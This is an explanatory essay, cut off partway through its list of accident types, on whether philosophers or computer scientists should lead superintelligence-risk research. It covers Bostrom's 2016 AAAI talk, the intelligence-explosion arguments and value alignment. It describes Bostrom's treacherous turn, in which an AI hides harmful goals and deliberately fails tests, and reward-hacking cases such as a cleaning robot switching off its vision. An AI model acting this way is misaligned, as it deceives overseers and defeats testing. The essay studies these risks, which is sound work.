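# Philosophers, computer scientists and the study of superintelligence risk: who is well placed, and what keeps the work going

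## The question and how it arose

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers think that building one would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others think the danger is remote or too vague to study. Research meant to prevent harm from AI systems is called AI safety, though people dispute what it covers. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that its designers or users intend. Philosophers and computer scientists have both worked on these problems, and members of each group have doubted that the other is fit to lead. They also disagree about institutions, particularly whether universities reward and fund work that takes many years.

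### The Phoenix talk

In February 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a keynote in Phoenix, Arizona, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. Bostrom then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and his book *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014. Most of his audience were computer scientists. That spring one of them, Vincent Conitzer of Duke University, judged in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that no speaker at the conference in recent memory had caused more controversy.

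In his talk, Bostrom made roughly the same argument as in his book. He said that people cannot assume a superintelligent system would adopt human values, and that a powerful enough one might seize control to secure its own rewards. According to TechRepublic's report, *Evolution to AI will be more radical than ape-to-human, says Nick Bostrom* (2016), he said this was very far off but insisted that people should not wait thirty years, until the machines are already here, to start thinking about it.

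Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, got a laugh on a panel afterwards by remarking that the talk had been blissfully free of data. He quickly added that the problem itself made this unavoidable. On Twitter he was blunter, writing, "We run code while Bostrom runs arguments." His concession on the panel removes most of the joke's force as a criticism, since nobody can have data on a machine that nobody has built. The lack of data counts just as much against confidently dismissing the risk.

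Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and AAAI's president, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems), and he asked what experiments could test the idea. He had already complained in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) that the phrase borrows from nuclear physics, as though researchers were handling a kind of "Smartonium" that would start a chain reaction once enough of it was in one place. Conitzer records no answer to the question about experiments, although AI systems that help with AI research have since given people something to measure. The magazine version of Conitzer's essay, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), mentions Dietterich's doubt but leaves out his question.

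The third objection came from Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University. He said it was as if Watson and Crick had discovered the structure of DNA and everyone had immediately turned to the ways people might abuse it. In the abstract for *Smart Robots and Their Impact on Employment* (2016), an AAAS session at another scientific meeting that same week, he wrote that by 2045 machines would be able to do a very significant fraction of the work that humans do. So he and Bostrom disagreed less about how capable machines would become than about which consequences already deserved attention.

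Other researchers' reactions are harder to judge. Conitzer saw some complain on social media that the invitation had given Bostrom credibility he did not deserve, while others pleaded for an open mind without endorsing his ideas. He assumed that most people shrugged and went back to work. Bostrom told TechRepublic that the acceptance had surprised him and that he would have expected a cooler welcome a few years earlier.

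Conitzer's own position was between the two camps. He thought Vardi's point was excellent, since some present worries will surely turn out to be unfounded, but he argued that by the same reasoning there must also be risks that nobody yet appreciates. He concluded that the people who know most about AI "cannot be complacent". He had a stake in the debate, because he held a grant for work on ethical decision-making by machines from the Future of Life Institute, a charity to which the entrepreneur Elon Musk had given $10 million. Still, he admitted that AI researchers did not see how to address superintelligence usefully, and he attributed much of their reluctance to the field's long struggle for scientific respectability.

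### Good's argument and its long neglect

The worry predates Bostrom. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computer science, voiced it in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as saying that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" The statistician I. J. Good turned the worry into an argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

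The version usually cited came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

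Later writers tend to drop that last clause. Two philosophical discussions that quote the passage at length, one from 2010 and one from 2012, both end the quotation just before it. This is unfortunate because nearly all of AI safety concerns that condition. Good took the condition seriously. He estimated the value of such a machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

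He also anticipated Etzioni's complaint by half a century, writing that the share of speculation needs to be highest in the early stages of any endeavour, and he did not apologise for his own. He thought somebody would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. His guess that it would use a very large artificial neural network, taught partly by reinforcement, looks much better.

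Academic philosophers did not seriously take up the argument until David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, restated it in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010). ("Singularity" is another name for the explosion, though people use it in several senses.) His version let critics see exactly what they had to deny. He wrote AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for a system at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has two premises: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Chalmers added the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning things such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

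The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++, which assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, disputed this assumption in his reply to Chalmers. According to Awret's (2012) summary in *Introduction*, Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability, in which case the explosion would peter out.

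Chalmers observed that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not taken great interest in all this, although one might have expected them to. Good was an eminent academic, but few people appreciated his article when it appeared. The later discussion went on mainly in internet forums, popular books and workshops organised by the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, which he thought was a shame.

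The remark is broadly right but needs two corrections. Chalmers made one himself, in a footnote that lists exceptions, including Bostrom. Even this exception fits the pattern, because *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) first appeared in a journal of futures studies, and a philosophy journal reprinted it only in 2006.

In 2008 AAAI's president convened a panel on long-term AI futures, which the footnote does not mention. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report by the panel's chairs (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes the members as leading AI researchers. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists both Dietterich and Etzioni, so neither man was new to the subject in Phoenix.

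The panel was not alarmed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, Selman recalled a general feeling that progress in AI called for careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. Selman also notes that the organisers took the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA as their model. That meeting fits poorly with Vardi's comparison, because it shows that biologists did stop to discuss the hazards of their work, about two decades after Watson and Crick's discovery.

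After 2010 the neglect ended fairly quickly. Chalmers's article drew more than twenty commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, an economist, a physicist and others. A year after Phoenix, AI researchers, including public sceptics, attended a meeting where prestigious speakers called for "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research, to applause. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) says the event made everyone believe everyone agreed, whether or not they did. By 2023 the worry had spread well into the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a survey from that year in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task.

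### Five kinds of question

Bostrom and his critics in Phoenix were partly talking past each other. One reason is that "the risk from superintelligence" covers at least five kinds of question, which call for different skills.

Some of the questions are conceptual, such as whether anyone can compare the intelligence of two very different systems. Chalmers granted that his argument depends on such comparisons being possible, since otherwise "AI+" and "AI++" mean nothing. Conceptual doubts persist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies to a critic who asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. It answers that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too, yet biological warfare is a real risk. This shows that a danger can exist before people have the concepts to describe it, but it does not define superintelligence.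 Conceptual research means clarifying terms, testing arguments and framing problems without running experiments.

At a workshop during the Phoenix conference, the physicist Max Tegmark asked a panel that included Conitzer whether they would want an artificially intelligent assistant to be conscious, and whether they would want it to be able to feel pain. Nobody took up the question about consciousness. Some people present suggested that pain might help the system learn to avoid bad actions. That answer was about whether pain would be useful, but Tegmark's question could equally have been a moral one, about what people ought to do and which beings count. Conitzer noticed that the large philosophical literature on conscious experience never came up.

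Chalmers collected some predictions about when, if ever, machines would surpass people. Good had predicted that it would happen by 2000; the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, between 2005 and 2030; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, by 2021 (in an article he later marked as obsolete). Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

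Empirical work addresses experimental questions, which somebody can settle or at least narrow by testing an actual system. One example is whether making a model more obedient also makes it easier to misuse. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tests trade-offs of this kind by adapting Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a written set of principles, and measuring the results against benchmarks for general safety and existential risk. It presents evidence that models built to be inherently subordinate to human authorities carry a greater risk of misuse. The experiments had a partly moral motive, since some researchers think near-future AI systems may have well-being that people must take into account. The benchmarks can measure how obedience affects safety, but not whether it would be wrong to impose obedience on a being with interests of its own.

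Engineering questions are about how to build a system so that it behaves as intended. A standard example is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. It is one of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 technical research agenda that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises. The other four are avoiding harmful side effects, supervising systems at scale, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those of training.

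Dietterich asked for an experiment to test a claim that Bostrom had defended by argument but that is essentially a prediction. The request was reasonable, but the lack of an experiment in 2016 did not show that the argument was bad. The argument also did not give engineers a design, even if it was good.

### What "well placed" means

How well placed a discipline is to study this risk depends on whether its members understand how AI systems work, or what philosophers have already worked out about minds and values. It also depends on their methods, since a method that suits one of the five kinds of question may be useless for the rest. Incentives matter too, because pay, promotion and the esteem of colleagues may or may not go to people who do this work well. Incentives can also reward the wrong thing. Critics speak of ethics-washing when an organisation employs or funds ethicists mainly to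 look responsible.

The last part of the question concerns time and independence. Long-horizon research may take many years to produce results, or may concern events many years away, and somebody has to pay for it in the meantime. The traditional protection is tenure, a permanent academic post that a university usually grants after evaluating several years of publication and teaching. Much research instead depends on soft money, meaning temporary grants or gifts that pay for posts the university has not promised to keep.

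A field can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Academic computer science, as Conitzer described it in 2016, did very well on knowledge but badly on incentives. The audience in Phoenix knew far more about how AI systems work than a typical philosophy department did. But researchers won their peers' respect through technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem, whether or not they thought the philosophical problems important. Someone who says that computer scientists should lead because they understand the machines has given a good reason based on knowledge, but has not addressed incentives or the other two criteria.

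### Who counts as a philosopher

The labels are also ambiguous. "Philosopher" can mean someone with a degree in the subject, someone with a post in a philosophy department, or someone who works by philosophical method, mostly argument. "Computer scientist" is ambiguous in the same way. Bostrom (2014) is a philosopher by department, since the title page of *Superintelligence* lists him as a professor in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. *Mind the Gap!* calls both him and Yudkowsky philosophers, but Yudkowsky made his career outside the universities, so in his case the word can only refer to his method. Conitzer teaches computer science, but his essay on the Phoenix talk is philosophy by method, since it contains no experiment and no algorithm.

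Many people in the dispute are neither philosophers nor computer scientists. The panel that followed the Phoenix talk included an economist, Erik Brynjolfsson, and a physicist, Tegmark, alongside Bostrom, Etzioni and Vardi, according to the caption in *High-powered panel tackles the big question* (2016). Later that year Etzioni argued in print that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell, a computer scientist, rebutted him in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In his published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

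Who gets credit for first warning of the risk depends on who counts as a philosopher. Turing was a mathematician, and Good was a statistician who wrote his 1965 paper from an Oxford college and a computer laboratory. If only members of philosophy departments count, people from the mathematical sciences warned of the risk decades before philosophers took much notice. But Good reasoned from definitions to a conclusion about a machine that does not exist, and if that counts as philosophy, the case for philosophers starts with him.

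## The case for philosophers

Several writers have supplied parts of the case for putting philosophers in the lead. It is easiest to judge as an argument with three premises:

1. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so experiments on present systems can settle only part of what people need to know.
2. Much of the rest turns on concepts, values and reasoning under uncertainty.
3. Philosophers have training in these.
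4. Therefore philosophers should lead on that part of the work.

The conclusion is modest, since it does not imply that philosophers have any authority over how to build or test a machine. Even so, it does not quite follow from the premises, because people can have the right training and still fail to produce useful answers, or produce them too late.

### Missing data

Bostrom made a similar argument long before Etzioni joked about his lack of data. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997), written at the London School of Economics, he proposed a new type of philosophy "whose aim is prediction", because fast technological change was making many empirical questions urgent. This proposal goes further than the argument above, since it gives philosophers some of the empirical questions too. He has not quite followed his own programme. According to the 2015 New Yorker profile *The Philosopher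 of Doomsday*, he rarely makes concrete predictions and relies on probability theory to find out what he can.

Present systems provide some evidence about superintelligence risk. Three philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), describe two examples in their survey *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*. In one, designers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In the other, a system learned to collect shields in a world with monsters, then kept collecting them in a world without monsters. Both experiments show that a trained system can pursue something its designers did not want, but they don't show whether a far more capable system would try to take power from people, which is the survey's main concern.

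Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a stronger argument for the first premise. Suppose engineers keep a very capable system in a sealed simulation and release it only after it has behaved well in many trials. A system with harmful goals might realise that good behaviour would get it released, and then act harmlessly until nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. He added that such a system might deliberately fail some tests so that its makers would underestimate it. If he is right, even good test results from the superintelligence itself would not show that it was safe.

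The same argument answers a simpler objection from the legal philosopher Brian Leiter. In Leiter Reports' *A computer scientist wonders* (2016), he found Bostrom's work "a bit silly" and asked why people could not literally pull the plug, though he allowed that he might have missed something. A system that expected people to switch it off for bad behaviour would give them no reason to until it was too late. Bales and colleagues add that software is easy to copy, so there might be no single plug, and that people may hand over power willingly because the systems are useful.

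John Danaher, a law lecturer at Galway, made a subtler objection in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher 2015). He compared the treacherous turn with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Atheists argue that some suffering seems to serve no greater good and so probably serves none, and that a good and all-powerful God would not allow such suffering. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to judge what suffering is for. Critics respond that, by this reasoning, a sceptical theist who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree cannot rule out that a rescue would prevent some greater good, and so has no clear reason to attempt one.

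Danaher thought that Bostrom blocked the step from "seems safe" to "is safe" in the same way, and that this led to a similar problem. If a clever enough machine can hide its abilities, then for all anyone knows IBM's quiz-playing Watson was hiding its own. One response is to call this absurd and give up or revise the idea of the treacherous turn. The other is to accept it, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and should shut down AI research now. Danaher saw one reason to favour the second response: theists can treat the whole of creation as evidence of God's intentions, whereas testers see a boxed machine only in an artificial setting. He did not choose between the two responses, but asked the participants to decide what standard they should use for claims about what a superintelligence might do.

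Probability theory supports a position between them. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a safe system always passes their test. If a dangerous system would fail nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If a dangerous system would usually spot the test and fail only one time in twenty, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. So good behaviour is weak evidence when there is a specific reason to think a dangerous system could fake it. Nobody had such a reason in Watson's case, so ordinary testing was good enough.

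However, this reply somewhat weakens the philosophers' case, because researchers can measure how often a system notices that people are testing it. Experiments may therefore settle more than the first premise implies.

### What experiments leave open

Bales and colleagues argue that AI risk differs from pandemics and nuclear weapons because the debate depends on distinctive issues in decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind. One of their examples is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at finding the means to an end. Two critics, Müller and Cannon, accept the thesis in that sense. But they think a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals. They think such a machine would revise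 its goals in search of ethical coherence. If they are right, the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two different senses. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity.

This conceptual work is useful because testing a chatbot would not have exposed the ambiguity. But philosophers are not always best placed to lead the research. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out that safety depends on the goals real systems will have, whatever goals are possible in principle. Human intentions and training methods will constrain those goals, so working out which goals systems will have is largely a job for people who train and study AI systems.

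Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion is another test of what philosophers can add. Massimo Pigliucci, a fellow philosopher who heard Chalmers present it in New York in 2009, thought it added nothing. He complained that Chalmers refused to define his terms, gave no reasons for his premises, and extrapolated from the growth of computing power without knowing what causes intelligence. He also thought the qualification "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless something proves it false.

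Whatever Chalmers said in the talk, his published version answers most of this. In his 2012 reply to the commentaries, Chalmers restated the argument with three premises, as in the talk, beginning with human-level AI. He gave reasons for each:

- People will build human-level AI within centuries, because they could emulate a brain, or reproduce by artificial means the evolution that led to one.
- Within decades of that, somebody will extend the same technology beyond the human level.
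- Much greater intelligence will follow within decades, because more intelligent systems will be proportionately better at designing others.

Chalmers also defined a defeater more exactly, as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. That makes the qualification less empty than Pigliucci thought. For example, Aleksander's point about diminishing returns is an objection to the third premise, and he cannot dismiss it as a defeater.

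Chalmers's exchange with the AI researcher Drew McDermott shows both the value and the limits of this kind of precision. McDermott objected that improvements can continue for ever without passing a limit. If the first gain is 1 unit and each later gain is half the one before, the total never reaches 2. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this case because each generation must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount δ, so n generations bring a gain of at least nδ. This reply is logically correct, but it does not show that a system δ better than the last will always be possible, and Chalmers accepted that a critic could still question this.

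So the definitions focused the dispute on the right questions but did not settle it. Chalmers had wanted anyone who rejected his conclusion to say which premise was wrong, and he counted this a partial success because three of the seven outright sceptics among his commentators engaged with the argument in detail. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, wrote that resolving such disagreements would take a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far anyone can improve it. AI researchers had not agreed on one. He quoted one of them, Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that growing complexity might one day stop AI research. Philosophers can help state that hypothesis clearly, but others will probably have to test it.

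### "Give the AI human values"

The second premise is most convincing on questions about values. An engineer told to "give the AI human values" must first decide what the system should respond to. *AI alignment*, a set of teaching slides from the computer science department at the University of California, Davis, lists four candidates: what a person tells the system to do, what the person intends, what the person would want if rational and informed, and what the system morally ought to do. The slides raise a doubt about each of the first three. Nobody can put everything into instructions, intentions can rest on mistakes, and even a well-informed person may want something harmful.

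An example that Brundage takes from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, shows the difference between the first two. A machine told to keep everyone "safe and happy" might seal people in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The machine would have followed the instruction, but hardly anyone who gave it would have meant that.

If the engineer decides to go by what people want, somebody must still decide which people count. In *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer outside academic philosophy, asked whether everyone now alive should share equally in the benefits of advanced AI, or whether people should get whatever AI services they can afford. He also asked about past and future people. A powerful system would greatly affect future people, but nobody can ask them what they want.

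The next choice is whether to align AI with the values people have now or those they would hold after reflection. A system aligned with the common values of 1700 would have protected slavery. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad suggest that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They do not think it is obvious what to align it with instead.

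Bostrom discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky called "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the machine should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer and better. The engineer would still have to decide what counts as thinking better, and what to do if people continued to disagree.

People's values would probably conflict, so the engineer also needs a way to combine them. Suppose there are three groups of equal size and three policies, A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy is chosen, a majority would vote to replace it with another. The engineer could instead add up the strength of people's preferences, but that needs a common scale for different people's feelings, and it would let a few people with intense wishes outweigh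 many with mild ones. Running a program that correctly applies either rule will not show the engineer which rule is fair.

Engineers can pick a rule and release the product, but the system then has an answer built into it that nobody has justified. This is a good reason to want philosophical work on alignment. It is a weaker reason to let philosophers settle the answer, because whose values should count is partly a political question, and being able to trace the consequences of every answer doesn't give someone the right to choose for everyone else.

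### Training and disagreement

Philosophers can claim practice with a method. According to *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, they usually begin with intuitions about particular cases, look for principles that make sense of them, and revise one or the other when they conflict. They hope to reach "reflective equilibrium", the best available fit between intuitions and principles. The essay compares this with a central problem in alignment, which is how a system should behave in situations unlike those it was trained on. People face much the same difficulty when they apply their values to cases that nobody has met before.

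Bostrom's book is some evidence that philosophical training helps. According to The New Yorker, his contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life. Brundage thought Bostrom's background showed in how well he found flaws in proposals for controlling a superintelligence, such as building an "oracle" that only answers questions. Brundage was less impressed by the chapters on policy. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which is hard to disagree with, but he says little about which technologies or how.

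Philosophers may be well prepared for alignment work, but few were doing it in 2019. That year Wei Dai asked William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, why there were so few. Apart from Bostrom, who occasionally published something relevant, Wei Dai knew of only one person with a philosophy background in technical alignment research, a PhD student. MacAskill said he had no great answer, but that there are not many philosophers and most already have projects. He guessed that others doubted the value of "agent foundations", the theoretical study of idealised agents, and felt they would need a year of machine learning before they could contribute.

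Wei Dai suspected that many philosophers simply did not know which problems were open to them, and so he wrote his list. Besides the distribution of benefits, it covers:

- decision theory, including "open source game theory", which concerns agents that can read each other's program code
- ethics for infinite or astronomically large universes
- how two AI systems that merge should combine their preferences
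- what correct philosophical reasoning is, and how to specify it in an AI design
- "metaethical policing", or checking proposals for hidden assumptions about what makes moral claims true.

MacAskill observed that philosophers were already working on several of these topics. Wei Dai replied that the purpose of the work matters. Decision theorists tend to ask which theory best fits people's intuitions about how humans should choose, whereas a designer needs to know what would happen if an AI followed a given theory and whether people would prefer that to the results of following another. This qualifies the third premise, because philosophers have relevant training but many would have to use it in a new way. In October 2025 Wei Dai said a few philosophers had called the list helpful, but he knew of no concrete follow-up.

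One reader who replied to Wei Dai's list agreed that philosophers could make important contributions, but his own list had almost no overlap with it. He wanted philosophers to clarify agency and goal-directed behaviour, starting from Daniel Dennett's work on when it is useful to predict something by treating it as a rational agent. He also wanted them to lay out the arguments that AI is dangerous as rigorously as possible. Both lists consist largely of conceptual problems, which supports the second premise. But people who want philosophers to lead should be able to say which problems they should lead on, and these two disagreed about that.

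Another reader complained that many of Wei Dai's questions have only unsatisfying answers. He thinks, for example, that no argument could be rigorous enough to establish one ethical theory as correct, and that people sent to mine such ground will become "sad miners". He may be right, but even an unsatisfying answer can guide designers. If nobody can establish which ethical theory is correct, they have reason to avoid designs that turn out well only if one particular theory is true. Wei Dai already recommends in his list designs that assume as little as possible about metaethics.

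The broader complaint is that philosophers never agree. Scientific American's *What Is Philosophy's Point?*, a response to a paper by Chalmers, suggests that discovering truth may not be philosophers' strength and that they should consider other goals. Bitton, in *Is Progress Possible In Philosophy?*, replies that progress, even in science, is more than accumulating discoveries. This defends philosophy as a whole, but an engineer preparing to release a system needs more definite answers.

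A better reply is that engineers can use philosophical work without waiting for philosophers to agree. The voting example above shows what one rule will do in a certain case, and philosophers who disagree about fairness can all accept that result. AI researchers also disagree about superintelligence. Chalmers sorted most of his commentators by their attitude to the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely. Of the eight AI researchers, three wholeheartedly endorsed the claim and two wholeheartedly rejected it. Of the nine academic philosophers, none wholeheartedly endorsed it, one rejected it, and most leaned one way or the other. The group is small and hand-picked, but nothing in it suggests that computer scientists alone would have reached a consensus.

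Chalmers asked for few people. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. They might not improve the outcome, but nobody can judge that without a good deal of thought first.

### Working to a deadline

In "Crunch time", the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what philosophers and mathematicians should work on. He repeats a colleague's barb that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. Bostrom argues that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. If somebody else would have proved a theorem ten years later, the first proof gives the world ten more years' use of it, which is worth little if nobody needs the theorem in those years.

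By this test, many classic philosophical problems can wait. Bostrom suggests that philosophers "postpone work on some of the eternal questions for a little while", leave them to successors who he hopes will be more competent, and meanwhile try to make sure there are such successors. According to Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 29* (2015), he wants people in the meantime to look for "crucial considerations", ideas that could reverse their view of whether a policy does good or harm, and to build up a group of capable people and donors who can respond to new information.

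All this assumes that time is short. Grace quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. One member of her group found the position somewhat reasonable but the comparison misleading, because everyone would notice if Mars became crowded, whereas the moment when safety work becomes possible may not be obvious and may come too late.

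Conitzer doubted the plan for another reason. He believed that philosophers make progress, but that it is "slow and hard-won", and he was not sure that anyone could safely reach a world with superintelligence while avoiding the eternal questions. The human-values example supports his doubt. An engineer who has to decide whose preferences count will eventually have to decide whether a machine's preferences count. That probably depends on whether the machine is conscious, and philosophers have been arguing about consciousness for centuries.

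Bostrom can fairly answer that he proposed postponing only some of the questions. Designers may also be able to keep a question open by building systems that defer to people and leave them free to change their minds. People could then use those systems to help with the philosophy. But Wei Dai expects advanced AI to speed up other kinds of intellectual work more than philosophy, which he sees as one reason to think advanced AI is dangerous. If Dai is right, the successors to whom Bostrom would leave these questions could be far more competent than people today at almost everything except answering them.

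## The case for computer scientists

The rival argument is that technical researchers should lead. How dangerous an AI system is depends on how people build and train it, and those who do this work know most about it. They are also the people who can run tests, and claims that nobody can test tend to mislead.

This argument is stronger than most of the complaints Bostrom heard in Phoenix, because even a computer scientist who fears superintelligence can accept every step of it.

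### What builders know

The danger clearly depends on training. One system, for example, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone because of the world in which its designers had trained it. Anyone who wants to predict such habits has to know how training works.

People who build AI systems also know which results matter. Conitzer gives the example of computers beating human champions at chess and later one of the best players at Go. The Go victory was much better evidence of what AI might do next. The chess programs used special-purpose techniques that had been largely ineffective on Go, while the winning Go program used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and was also producing surprising progress in recognising speech and images. An outsider could easily have seen the two victories as similar.

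However, people who build AI systems know existing ones far better than future ones. Conitzer also points out that most AI researchers had dismissed the work behind deep learning until a few stubborn people got impressive results from it. They misjudged one of the most important developments in their own field. Outsiders might have done no better, but this is a reason not to assume that people with technical knowledge can predict how AI will develop.

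AI researchers learned from their own mistakes to distrust untested claims. In the 1950s, early programs did things few people had expected, and researchers promised far more. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed on real problems, so funders cut back and the field's reputation suffered. After this happened more than once, many people working on machine learning no longer wanted to be called AI researchers.

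The early promises were testable, and testing showed that they were wrong, so this history doesn't establish that untestable claims mislead. It supports a more modest approach to claims about superintelligence, in which researchers can look for parts to test and be less confident about the rest.

### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016, a month after the Phoenix talk, AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows on Etzioni's behalf. AAAI honours Fellows for sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey's only question was when they thought "we will achieve" superintelligence, with Bostrom's definition quoted. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied, a response rate of 41%.

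| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon, which would mean that 74 of the 80 replies supported his view.

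Dafoe and Russell replied that the survey had never asked about a threat. Russell, one of the best-known computer scientists warning of the danger, had answered "more than 25 years". They added that Etzioni could just as easily have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", and that his reasoning would also excuse people from worrying about climate change. Bostrom had explicitly said that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe was not neutral, since FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, listed him as a research associate, but anyone can check what the survey asked by reading the question.

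To decide when to start work on safety, people need to know how long the work will take as well as when superintelligence will arrive. If superintelligence is forty years away, they must start within ten years if making it safe takes thirty, but within thirty-five if it takes five. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made this argument. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but called for more research immediately on the grounds that the work would take several decades. Etzioni's poll estimated when superintelligence would arrive, but not how long it would take to make it safe.

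By contrast, the twenty Fellows who answered "never" have no reason to prepare for superintelligence if they think it is impossible. Dafoe and Russell answer such people with a story about Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day. On 11 September 1933, he described the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against confident denial, but because Rutherford was a leading technical expert, it also counts against giving such experts the last word.

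In his published response, Etzioni still maintained that scientists should use data to assess statements about the risk of AI. That is fair, but his own data were about when superintelligence might arrive rather than how risky it would be.

### A cleaning robot

A more useful response to the lack of data came in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They deliberately turned from superintelligence to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and did not try to answer Dietterich's question about testing an intelligence explosion. They thought that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise, and that accidents could be discussed productively without them.

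They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If the reward is only for moving a box, the robot may knock over a vase that stands in the way (a negative side effect). If the reward is for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask people about every object it finds (scalable oversight).
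- The objective may be right and the learning may still go wrong. A robot that experiments with mopping should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). A robot that learned its trade in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office (distributional shift).

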